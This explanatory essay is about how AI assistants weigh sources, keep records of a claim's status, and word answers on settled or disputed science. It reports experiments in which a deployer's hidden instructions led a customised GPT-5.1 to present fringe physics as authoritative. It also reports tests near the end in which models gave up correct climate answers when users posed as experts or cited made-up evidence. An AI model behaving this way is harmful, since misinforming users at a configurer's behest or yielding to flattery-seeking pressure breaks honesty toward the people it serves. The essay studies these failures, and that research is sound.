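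Two physicists on the team chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and which nobody can yet derive from theory. The team uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1 without web access. Its instructions were to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

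The customised versions gave fluent, detailed answers. One described the fine-structure constant as following from deeper laws and listed ten derivations, including ones from the packing of spheres and the mathematics of chaos, without mentioning that these were competing derivations. The physicists marked each answer out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the customised version 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, most of the customised version's marks were zero. Members of the team who weren't physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

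The experiment shows that whoever configures an assistant can alter its account of settled science in a few days without changing the model's weights, and that a user would see nothing unusual. The instructions told GPT-5.1 to trust the fringe papers and forbade the obvious check, and no test used the same papers without instructions, so the experiment does not show that the model would accept them on its own.

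A hoax offers some evidence about models without such instructions. Researchers published information about an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time. Several popular chatbots then presented it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that chatbots were vulnerable even when the information was obviously wrong. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (2026) reports that the hoax also fooled three researchers, who cited the fake papers in a medical journal that later retracted their article. Comparing sources would have helped little at first, because there was no genuine research on the condition to contradict the hoax. A careful assistant would have had to notice that every mention led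 back to the same few papers.

### Is the missing ingredient social?

Collins and Thorne think the problem has a more basic cause than careless reading. Harry Collins, a sociologist, spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard detectors could not work as their builders believed. One physicist called it "professionally done", but they all decided not to pursue it. Collins drew eight reasons for that decision from their replies and his own knowledge of the field. He and Thorne argue that these reasons rest almost entirely on unspoken knowledge, which scientists pick up by talking to one another in small groups that no language model can join.

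Many of the eight reasons do leave written traces, however, and an assistant with a search tool could look for them.

| Why the physicists ignored the paper | What a search could find |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Little |
| Something about the style was off | Perhaps similar papers to compare |
| They had never heard of the journal | Whether the main indexes list it |
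| They had never heard of the author | The author's publications and who cites them |
| They had never come across this or similar work by the author | Earlier papers and replies to them |
| The author had achieved little in science | Citations, posts and prizes |
| The same few people wrote for the journal and cited one another | Citation records, though with no agreed cut-off |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, long after physicists had lost interest in the subject | The history of the argument |

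Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written text, but they object that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea. For example, a filter based on reputation and past failures could have rejected the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community judged by checking the argument itself. A model can also check the argument, at least in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, which also counts against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have written.

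In most sciences an assistant can't check the whole argument, so it has to weigh sources, and current models do this unevenly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. In most cases the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference, even though repetition isn't independent evidence. Extra training cut this effect by up to 79.2%. Preferring government sources is also risky, because it would lead a model to accept the CDC's 2025 page on autism over the researchers who disagreed with it.

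In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice bad evidence when several sources disagree. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide (2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400)).

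The researchers measured how far each model moved towards that source:

source preference = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

In one example, the source reported 49% and the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the source's interval suspiciously narrow but still estimated 52 to 55%, a source preference of 0.8 to 0.9. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to review the statistics of such a claim on its own, it always identified the impossible interval. When the claim appeared among other sources, it gave impossible statistics a weight of 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 it gave valid ones.

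Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that prompts can help the strongest models, although they conclude that prompts can't fix the problem because warnings made models distrust good statistics as well as bad. When the prompt told Opus 4.5 to check that each source's statistics were consistent, the weight it gave impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while the weight it gave valid ones fell by only 0.05. With a checklist of the exact errors to look for, GPT-5.4's weights fell by 0.22 and 0.04, respectively. The checklist is unrealistic because it names the error in advance, but a general instruction to check the numbers is easy to add.

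Neither experiment let the models look up who had written a source or how specialists had received it, so neither tests Collins and Thorne's argument directly. A better test would give an assistant web access and a mix of the viXra papers and unusual papers that physicists did take seriously, without telling it to believe any of them. Ordinary ChatGPT did well on gravitational waves, which suggests that written text is enough when a question has been settled for years. Collins and Thorne's argument is stronger for a week-old result, because specialists' doubts may exist only in conversation and a search would find the paper but no reply to it.

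## How should the status of a claim be recorded so that it can be revised?

An assistant that weighs the sources afresh for every question does the same work thousands of times and may reach a different verdict each time. It could instead consult a record that a person or a program had made earlier, and return to the sources only when the record was likely to be out of date. As a proposal, each entry could cover one claim and have seven fields:

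- the exact claim and its scope
- the certainty of the evidence
- how far experts agree
- official positions, listed by body
- the date of the last check
- the sources
- what would change the assessment.

Anyone revising an entry would add a new dated version and leave the old one readable, as Wikipedia does. A good test of this design is a claim in theoretical computer science that experts believed for decades and that turned out to be false in October 2026. By then, hundreds of other results depended on it.

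### A widely believed hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether a row of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the row satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT also grows exponentially, whatever the algorithm. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n switches.

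Nobody had proved ETH, but researchers assumed it to prove lower bounds, limits on how fast any algorithm for a problem can be. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version, SETH, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future. In about 2024 Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, drafted a post that called ETH "widely believed". He published the draft in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after ETH had been disproved.

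On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0 the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies it. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Anthropic soon posted its own proof, and two computer scientists wrote simpler ones, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

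The new algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

Experts are still working through the proof. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The three are unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement. They plan to produce a version of the proof that people can read in full, hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027, according to Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report.

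### The entry for ETH

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. This concerns n growing without limit, not formulas of practical size. |
| Certainty of the evidence | Settled as false. A computer has checked one proof, and there are several others. |
| Expert agreement | Before: "widely believed" (Gasarch, about 2024). After: "safe to assume" that it is false (Fortnow, 28 October 2026). No survey. |
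| Official positions | None |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Sources | The OpenAI and Anthropic proofs; Fortnow; Szeider on scope; Cook on the simpler proof |
| What would change the assessment | A mistake in the Lean statement, together with separate errors in all the other proofs. Look again after the online review meeting. |

The scope matters because a reader could easily take "ETH is false" to mean that computers can now solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. The evidence field also has to identify what the computer checked. Szeider examined the Lean statement for the weaker bound and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

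The field for official positions is empty here, but an entry on the MMR vaccine and autism would use it to list the CDC's change of position in November 2025 and the WHO's reaffirmation of its own position that December. Neither would alter the evidence field unless the editor could cite a new study, so a change of government could not quietly change the verdict.

Old versions of an entry should also be kept, because an assistant judging an old paper needs to know both whether a claim was true and what experts believed when the paper was written. ETH was already false in 2016, but most experts believed it then, so a 2016 paper that said they did was right about their view.

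### Why not a single probability?

A single probability would be simpler than seven fields. An assistant can multiply it by the harm an error would cause, compare it with the probability of another claim, and later score it against what happened. With seven fields, someone still has to combine them into an answer, and two assistants could combine the same fields differently.

The same probability can describe very different situations. A probability of 50% could fit a question that nobody has studied or one on which two large groups of experts still disagree after years of work. An assistant should probably search for new studies in the first case and explain the dispute in the second.

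A probability also doesn't record why people believe the claim. In his draft, Gasarch gave only two reasons for believing ETH: many people had failed to find a faster algorithm, which he noted was not mathematical evidence, and it was his opinion. If an entry had listed those failed attempts as the main support, anyone reading it in mid-2026, when AI systems were starting to solve open problems in large numbers, could have seen that ETH was about to face many more attempts.

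Recording a separate probability for each claim hides the assumptions that claims share. Suppose an assistant gives ETH a probability of 90% and records ten lower bounds that follow from it, each also at 90%. All ten are true if ETH is, so the chance that they are all true is at least 90%. If the assistant treats them as independent, it will instead calculate 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An entry could still include the probability of an event that people can check later, such as a change in the entry's verdict before January 2028. The other fields would then give the reasons for that number, much as the IPCC states the evidence and agreement behind its confidence levels.

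### What happens to the results that assumed it

According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, contain lower bounds that assume ETH. The proofs that some problem is hard *if* ETH is true are still valid, and they make up nearly all of the decades of research that a *WIRED* headline, quoted in the paper, called "irrelevant". As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. But there is now one less reason to believe most of the lower bounds, and what happens next differs from one to another.

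Several examples concern cliques. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another.

| Lower bound that assumed ETH | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No algorithm finds a clique of k points among n in f(k) × n^(o(k)) steps | ETH no longer supports it, and nobody has refuted it |
| No algorithm finds a round trip through every point of a flat network in 2^(o(√n)) steps | A slightly weaker limit follows from an older hypothesis |
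| No algorithm finds the largest clique among n points in 2^(o(n)) steps | False |

For the second row, Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent by a fixed power, such as from n to n^0.99. The new algorithms reduce it by less than that, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. The hypothesis still rules out solving the round-trip problem in 2^(n^0.49) steps, but not every improvement on 2^√n.

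The third row, one of Fortnow's examples of what followed from ETH, fails for a separate reason. The clique problem can be turned into a 3-SAT problem, with one switch for each point and a proportional number of extra switches to count the chosen points. The new algorithm therefore solves it in fewer than 2^(cn) steps too. A program that updated the record would have to distinguish the claim in this row, which the algorithm refutes, from the claim in the first row, which has only lost support.

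The same distinction came up weeks later with a related assumption. Fischer (2026) refuted it in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, using an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI. He writes that many lower bounds "have now lost their basis", but for some problems the result directly gives faster algorithms. One is Max-3-SAT, which asks for the setting that satisfies as many rules as possible.

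Researchers can also find new support for an old result. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many of the ETH bounds from a different standard assumption about cliques, with a technical condition on which algorithms the bounds exclude. In contrast, *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes a network of results whose proofs remain intact but have "no valid source of hardness".

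### Programs that remember reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that handles this kind of change, called a truth maintenance system. It stores each belief with its justifications, which list the other beliefs it relies on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the program rechecks every belief that relied on it.

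The justification for the bound in the first row of the table has two parts, ETH and a proof that the bound follows from ETH. If ETH is marked "out", this justification fails, and the bound must be marked "out" too unless it has another. Szeider's separate hypothesis about cliques in a square grid may provide another, since Molter explains that it implies the same bound. An assistant that accepts the grid hypothesis would keep the bound "in" and change the recorded justification.

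"Out" means only that the program has no working justification for a belief. The opposite belief isn't "in" unless it has a justification of its own. Most of the bounds that relied on ETH are in this position.

A justification in Doyle's system can also include exceptions, so an assistant could accept a paper's finding unless it finds a retraction notice. The system rejects circular support, such as two reviews whose only evidence for a claim is each other.

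*On the logic of theory change* (1985), by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, presents the AGM theory, named after their initials. The theory is a logical account of how beliefs should change rationally, whatever program carries out the change. To *contract* a set of beliefs is to give one up, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows from the rest. To *revise* the set is to add a new belief while keeping the whole consistent. This can be done by giving up the opposite belief and then adding the new one. An assistant that learned that ETH had been refuted would give up ETH and then add that ETH is false.

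The AGM theory aims to give up no more beliefs than necessary, which causes a problem with scientific claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that a set of beliefs in the AGM model includes everything that follows from it. A lower bound that an assistant believed only because of ETH therefore has the same status in the set as any other belief, with no record of where it came from. The assistant may then keep the bound after giving up ETH, even though its only reason for believing the bound is gone.

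One AGM rule, recovery, is especially controversial. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and later takes it back, all the original beliefs return. Suppose an assistant believes, based on a paper, that a drug cuts heart attacks by 30%, and therefore also that the drug cuts heart attacks. The journal retracts the paper, and the assistant gives up both beliefs. A sound trial then shows that the drug does cut heart attacks, but by less than 30%. Under recovery, the assistant would have to believe the 30% figure again as soon as it accepted that the drug works.

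According to an older version of the encyclopedia entry, recovery fails in models that store a *belief base*, a limited list of statements from which the rest follow. With a base, the 30% figure would have been removed along with the retracted paper and stayed out. The status record should work this way and list each claim with its sources, so that removing the reasons for a deduction also removes the deduction.

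Both approaches treat beliefs as either held or not held, whereas evidence in most sciences comes in degrees. If a journal retracts one of ten trials that support a treatment, the treatment may still work. The links should therefore trigger a new check of the dependent claims, and whoever does the check should decide whether those claims still stand. Mathematics is the exception, because a program can sometimes work out the consequences exactly.

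### Systems that already do part of the job

In a living systematic review, researchers search for new studies frequently, often every month, and update the review when they find something important. The WHO used a similar method for its guideline on drugs for COVID-19. Such reviews are a better source for the evidence field than an automatic system would be, because specialists weigh each study. But they are expensive, cover a small share of questions, and go out of date if the team stops updating them.

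The Retraction Watch Database lists tens of thousands of withdrawn papers, with the date and reason for each. Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers scholarly papers, bought it in 2023 and made it free to use. An assistant can check a paper against the list in a fraction of a second. But the list covers papers rather than claims. A claim may still have other support after a paper is retracted, and many wrong papers are never retracted. If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were refuted, journals would have no reason to retract papers proving lower bounds that assume it, since the proofs would still be correct. The database therefore wouldn't show that those bounds had lost their support.

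Claim-level knowledge graphs come closest to the proposed record. They store statements in a form that software can search and combine. A nanopublication, for example, contains a single statement with where it came from and who published it. Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, lets editors attach sources and dates to a statement, and mark it as preferred or deprecated without deleting it. Fact-checkers' ClaimReview data has similar fields for one reviewer's verdict. However, these formats mostly record that someone made a statement. They have no standard way to show how far experts agree or what evidence would change their minds, and they don't alert editors to claims that relied on a deprecated one.

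An assistant could combine these systems by linking an entry's evidence field to a living review, where one exists, and checking its sources field against the retraction database. Most of the new work would be in recording expert agreement, dependencies and what would change the assessment.

### When to look again

If claims of some kind change at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that one of them has changed after t years is

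1 − e^(−ht)

The reason is that a claim survives a short period d with a probability of about 1 − hd, and multiplying this over all the short periods in t years gives e^(−ht). With h = 0.05 and t = 1.5, the chance of a change is about 7%. The assistant should recheck when this chance times the cost of a stale answer is greater than the cost of a search. If a search costs s and a stale answer costs C, the longest sensible wait is

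t = −ln(1 − s/C) / h

The table shows the result for h = 0.05 and h ≈ 0.006. The lower rate comes from 204 updated Cochrane reviews, of which 4% changed their conclusions in about seven years.

| Cost of a stale answer | Longest wait if h = 0.05 | Longest wait if h = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 searches | 2.1 years | 18 years |
| 20 searches | 1 year | 8.5 years |
| 1,000 searches | 7 days | 2 months |
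| 10,000 searches | 18 hours | 6 days |

For a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could injure someone, the assistant should in effect search every time. The rule assumes that a search would correct a wrong answer. If it does so only 60% of the time, the expected benefit is 60% as large, and the assistant should wait longer before searching or, better, search more carefully.

A shared record changes the calculation, because one check improves every answer until the next. Suppose that users ask about a claim n times a year and the record's keeper checks it every T years. Over a short interval the average chance that the entry is stale is about hT/2, so the yearly cost is s/T for searches plus nChT/2 for stale answers. This is lowest when

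T = √(2s / (nhC))

If h = 0.05, a stale answer is as bad as having to run 20 searches, and users ask 1,000 questions a year, the best interval between checks is about 16 days. The first formula gave a limit of one year for a single user asking once.

Assuming that claims are overturned at a constant rate is convenient but often misleading. In October 2026, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was refuted along with two other old assumptions, about finding three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) and about finding the shortest routes in a network (APSP). If each had independently had a 1 in 30 chance of being refuted in any year, the chance of all three being refuted in a given month would have been about 1 in 47 million. They were refuted together because AI systems had become good at one kind of work. Fischer notes that an algebraic algorithm refuted each of them. When one entry changes,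 the assistant should therefore recheck others with the same kind of support, however recently it last checked them.

The rate can also fall with age. Suppose that half of all new findings have a 10% yearly chance of changing and the other half a 0.1% chance. The average starts at about 5%, but after 30 years most of the fragile findings have already changed, and the average among the rest is about 0.6%. Using 5% throughout would suit new findings but lead to too many checks of old ones. Age is only limited evidence that a finding will last, though, since ETH had survived for 27 years.

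In many research areas, a claim's status is most likely to change around known dates, such as the end of a large trial or the publication of a new guideline. For such claims, the field that records what would change the assessment is a better guide than any rate of change. The entry for ETH, for example, can name the review meetings there. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses that researchers could fall back on in turn if the one they now rely on fails.

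### The cost of upkeep and the appearance of precision

Maintaining even a modest record of 10,000 entries would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time jobs, if each entry needed two hours of a specialist's time annually. AI can do much of the searching, but the strongest model in the ChronoEvo test was clinically wrong in about one in twelve updates, even when given the new guideline. People should at least check changes to entries that affect many users or could cause serious harm. The record can leave out claims that people rarely ask about, since an assistant can search for those when asked.

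The formulas above can make the schedule look more exact than it is. Suppose an assistant's developers follow 20 claims for two years and two of them change. The estimated rate is h = 0.05 per year, but the data fit any rate from about 0.006 to 0.18. If giving a stale answer is as bad as having to run 20 searches, the longest sensible wait could be anywhere from about three months to more than eight years. It would be more honest to sort claims into a few groups, such as those to check at every question, every month or every year, and to choose the shorter interval in doubtful cases because searches take little effort.

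A neglected entry can do more harm than a missing one, because its structured format makes an old judgement look current. For example, PolitiFact's note on Yan's claim has listed its review as pending since May 2021. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date. If nobody has checked the entry by then, the assistant should treat it like any other old document and search again before relying on it.

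## What should an assistant say about an open, changing or politically disputed question?

Someone who asks whether people are causing climate change wants a few sentences, not a seven-field record, so the assistant has to decide what to report from the record and how firmly to word it. It has five main policies to choose from.

| Policy | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| State the consensus | Settled questions | Open questions, or a consensus that has just changed |
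| Describe the spread of expert views | Open questions that experts have studied | Settled questions, where a few dissenters can look like half the field |
| Give both sides equally | Disputes about values, such as who should pay for cutting emissions | Factual questions on which the evidence favours one side |
| Give the model's own assessment | Questions whose whole argument is in writing, such as a proof | Questions that depend on what specialists know but haven't published |
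| Decline | Questions on which the model has nothing useful to offer | Most others, because the user may then ask a worse source |

No single policy suits every question, and many questions have parts that need different policies. For example, "Should we cut emissions quickly, given that people are warming the planet?" contains a settled claim about warming and a dispute about values. An assistant would misrepresent the science if it gave both sides equal weight on the whole question, and it would present a political choice as a scientific finding if it stated a consensus on the whole question.

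### How firm to be

OpenAI's first published rules for its models, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of an answer. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't fix how much better each outcome is than the next, but some invented scores show how it works. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −8 and −20 points, and the assistant's answer is right with probability p. Then

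expected score if firm = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

expected score if hedged = 8p − 8(1 − p) = 16p − 8

Hedging beats silence when p is above 50%, and a firm answer beats a hedged one when p is above about 86%. If a confident mistake could injure someone and loses 80 points, the second threshold rises to about 97%. An assistant should therefore word an answer about a drug dose more cautiously than an equally well-supported one about dinosaurs. But an assistant that hedges on every settled question gives up two points each time.

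On an open question, the assistant can often avoid this trade-off by saying that the question is open. For example, it can say with confidence that physicists don't know what dark matter consists of.

### What developers ask for

The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

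"Objectively" could mean treating both sides alike or following the evidence, which lead to different answers on climate change. The Model Spec version that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced in February 2025 favored the second meaning, telling the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. That rule probably still reflects what OpenAI wants, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text and its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar". But the rule is ambiguous when acceptance and evidence diverge. If half of voters but almost no experts hold a view, the attention it should get depends on whose acceptance counts.

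Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Questions that mix settled facts with political values are among the hard ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why did scientists stop believing in global warming?", which an assistant can't answer well until it has corrected the premise.

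Users can change some of these defaults more easily than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that the model's factual stance doesn't change with the mood of a conversation. Expressing uncertainty was less protected in the February 2025 version. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a guideline, which context alone can override. A model could therefore drop its caveats because a user sounded impatient with them, even if the user never asked it to.

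OpenAI (2025) also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, so the promise wouldn't stop another company from telling a model to trust fringe physics, as in the viXra experiment.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. To measure how closely they follow it, OpenAI has another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, mark each response from 1 to 7 against a written standard. OpenAI then converts the median of five marks into a pass or a fail. As in the guideline test, the judge may be biased towards its own company's models.

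Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, is more explicit about false balance. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on the most divisive political issues to itself. But the constitution applies this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state the answer plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

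Anthropic had published a test of even-handedness two months earlier. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political viewpoints, such as essays for and against the same policy, and compared the quality of the two responses. This method suits political arguments. But on a settled factual question, a reader given two equally persuasive essays couldn't tell from them which one is true.

Other companies have had different priorities. Meta said in April 2025 that it wanted its Llama 4 models to articulate both sides of contentious issues and refuse fewer political questions. In July 2025, xAI publicly instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. In 2024, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections. Each approach addresses a real fault, but only a rule about the weight of evidence helps an assistant tell a settled question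 from an open one.

### What readers learn from "scientists agree"

Stating the consensus can change how much agreement people think there is among scientists. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that this perception is a "gateway belief", meaning that correcting it changes people's own beliefs, which then changes the policies they support. They asked about 1,100 Americans what share of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change, told most of them that the figure was 97%, and asked again. The average estimate among those who saw the message rose by about 13 percentage points.

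The later steps of the model are more doubtful. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original analysis had found that people whose estimates rose also tended to shift their beliefs, but that correlation doesn't show that the message changed their beliefs.

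Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a larger test in 2024, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They measured effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's answers spread. The last column below converts each effect into where an average person who saw the message would rank among people who hadn't, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | An average person moves from the 50th percentile to |
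|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.11 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (could be zero) | 51st |

A 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines found a similar pattern. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. There were too few vaccine experiments to support a separate conclusion about vaccines.

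Kahan had also warned that such messages could drive political groups further apart, because people dismiss evidence that threatens their side. In the 27-country test, the messages instead worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those who trusted climate scientists less, as both groups had more room to change their views.

Kahan was largely right that the message has little effect on policy views, and van der Linden was right that it corrects a mistaken belief about what scientists think. The second result matters more for an assistant, because its job is to answer the question accurately, whether or not the answer changes anyone's view of a carbon tax.

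### What two sides do to a reader

Giving both sides equal space can obscure how much experts agree. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts strongly agreed from issues on which they didn't, even though they could see the full count. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

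Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found much the same for vaccines and autism in 2013. They assigned 327 people at random to read different news articles. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only the case against a link.

Koehler's result is more awkward for AI assistants, which often describe two positions at similar length and add a line about which has more support. That line is worth including, because later experiments on climate change found that statements about the weight of evidence reduce the harm, but it may not remove the harm entirely. If one side has very little evidence, the assistant should also give it very little space.

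An assistant should still state uncertainty where it exists. In a 2020 study, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range lowered people's trust only slightly, whereas saying vaguely that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. "Between 2.5°C and 4°C" is therefore better for trust than "scientists aren't sure", and more informative.

### What ChatGPT told one team about measles

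Pennsylvania had more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026 by early October, the most of any state. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes how a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT questions a hesitant parent might ask. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism. It cited the CDC for the recommended doses but didn't follow the agency's 2025 page on autism.

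The team then asked for help avoiding the vaccine. When they asked for arguments to give a doctor, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. They also asked for a doctor who would let them refuse, and ChatGPT found a practice that accepts unvaccinated children but noted that the practice might not sign exemptions.

One answer was weaker than Ross's generally favourable account suggests. When asked for the key papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT said it would separate genuine side effects from findings that later work had contradicted, but it listed no papers. The vaccine has documented side effects, including occasional seizures from fever. A parent who asks about them and gets nothing may conclude that the assistant is hiding something.

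The test was informal, so it can't show how often ChatGPT answers this well.

### Do chatbots spread vaccine myths?

A poll from the same year seems to point the other way. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May. Of those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used AI for this. The link remained when KFF controlled for factors such as age, race, education and political party.

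The poll doesn't show that chatbots caused the belief. People who already doubt vaccines may turn to a chatbot because they don't expect their doctor to take them seriously. Social media use or distrust of doctors could also lead people both to use chatbots and to believe the myth. Among people who used social media weekly for health advice, 37% leaned towards the myth, against 16% of those who never used it for that, and the same people may also use chatbots. The controls that KFF names for the chatbot comparison don't include social media use or distrust of doctors. The poll also didn't record what any chatbot had answered.

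A hidden factor would have to be strong to explain the whole gap alone. Suppose chatbots have no effect, and half of the people who distrust doctors believe the myth, compared with 15% of everyone else. Then 57% of weekly users but only 14% of never-users would have to distrust doctors to produce the poll's figures. A combination of weaker causes is more plausible, and chatbots could be one of them.

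KFF found no notable change in views on this myth in recent years, but chatbots could still have increased belief in it. Weekly users are 20% of adults, so even if chatbots caused the entire 15-point gap, belief among all adults would be only 3 points higher, which is the poll's margin of error.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask a chatbot or look elsewhere, and measure their beliefs before and after. Thomas Costello and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, which an ordinary chatbot isn't told to do.

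### When the user pushes back

A good first answer helps little if the assistant abandons it when someone objects. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of this on climate questions. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models by disagreeing, posing as experts and arguing from made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The headline of BusinessGreen's *Sycophantic by design* (2026) overstates this finding by suggesting that models abandon climate facts whenever a user objects.

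The UNESCO report gives no results by model for this test, so Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, after he had claimed to be a scientist. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough objections could also get a chatbot to repeat that the Earth is flat, though the university says companies have made substantial changes since.

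A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test that challenges only correct ones. But if the Riemann hypothesis were proved and a user told the model about the proof, it would still answer that the question was open. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged older models on both right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models moved from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Training a model simply to resist challenges would reduce both figures.

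How much an objection should change an assistant's confidence in an answer depends on how likely the answer was to be right. Suppose users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by three. An answer that was 99% likely to be right is still 97% likely, so the assistant should keep it. One that was 60% likely falls to 33%, so the assistant should recheck it.

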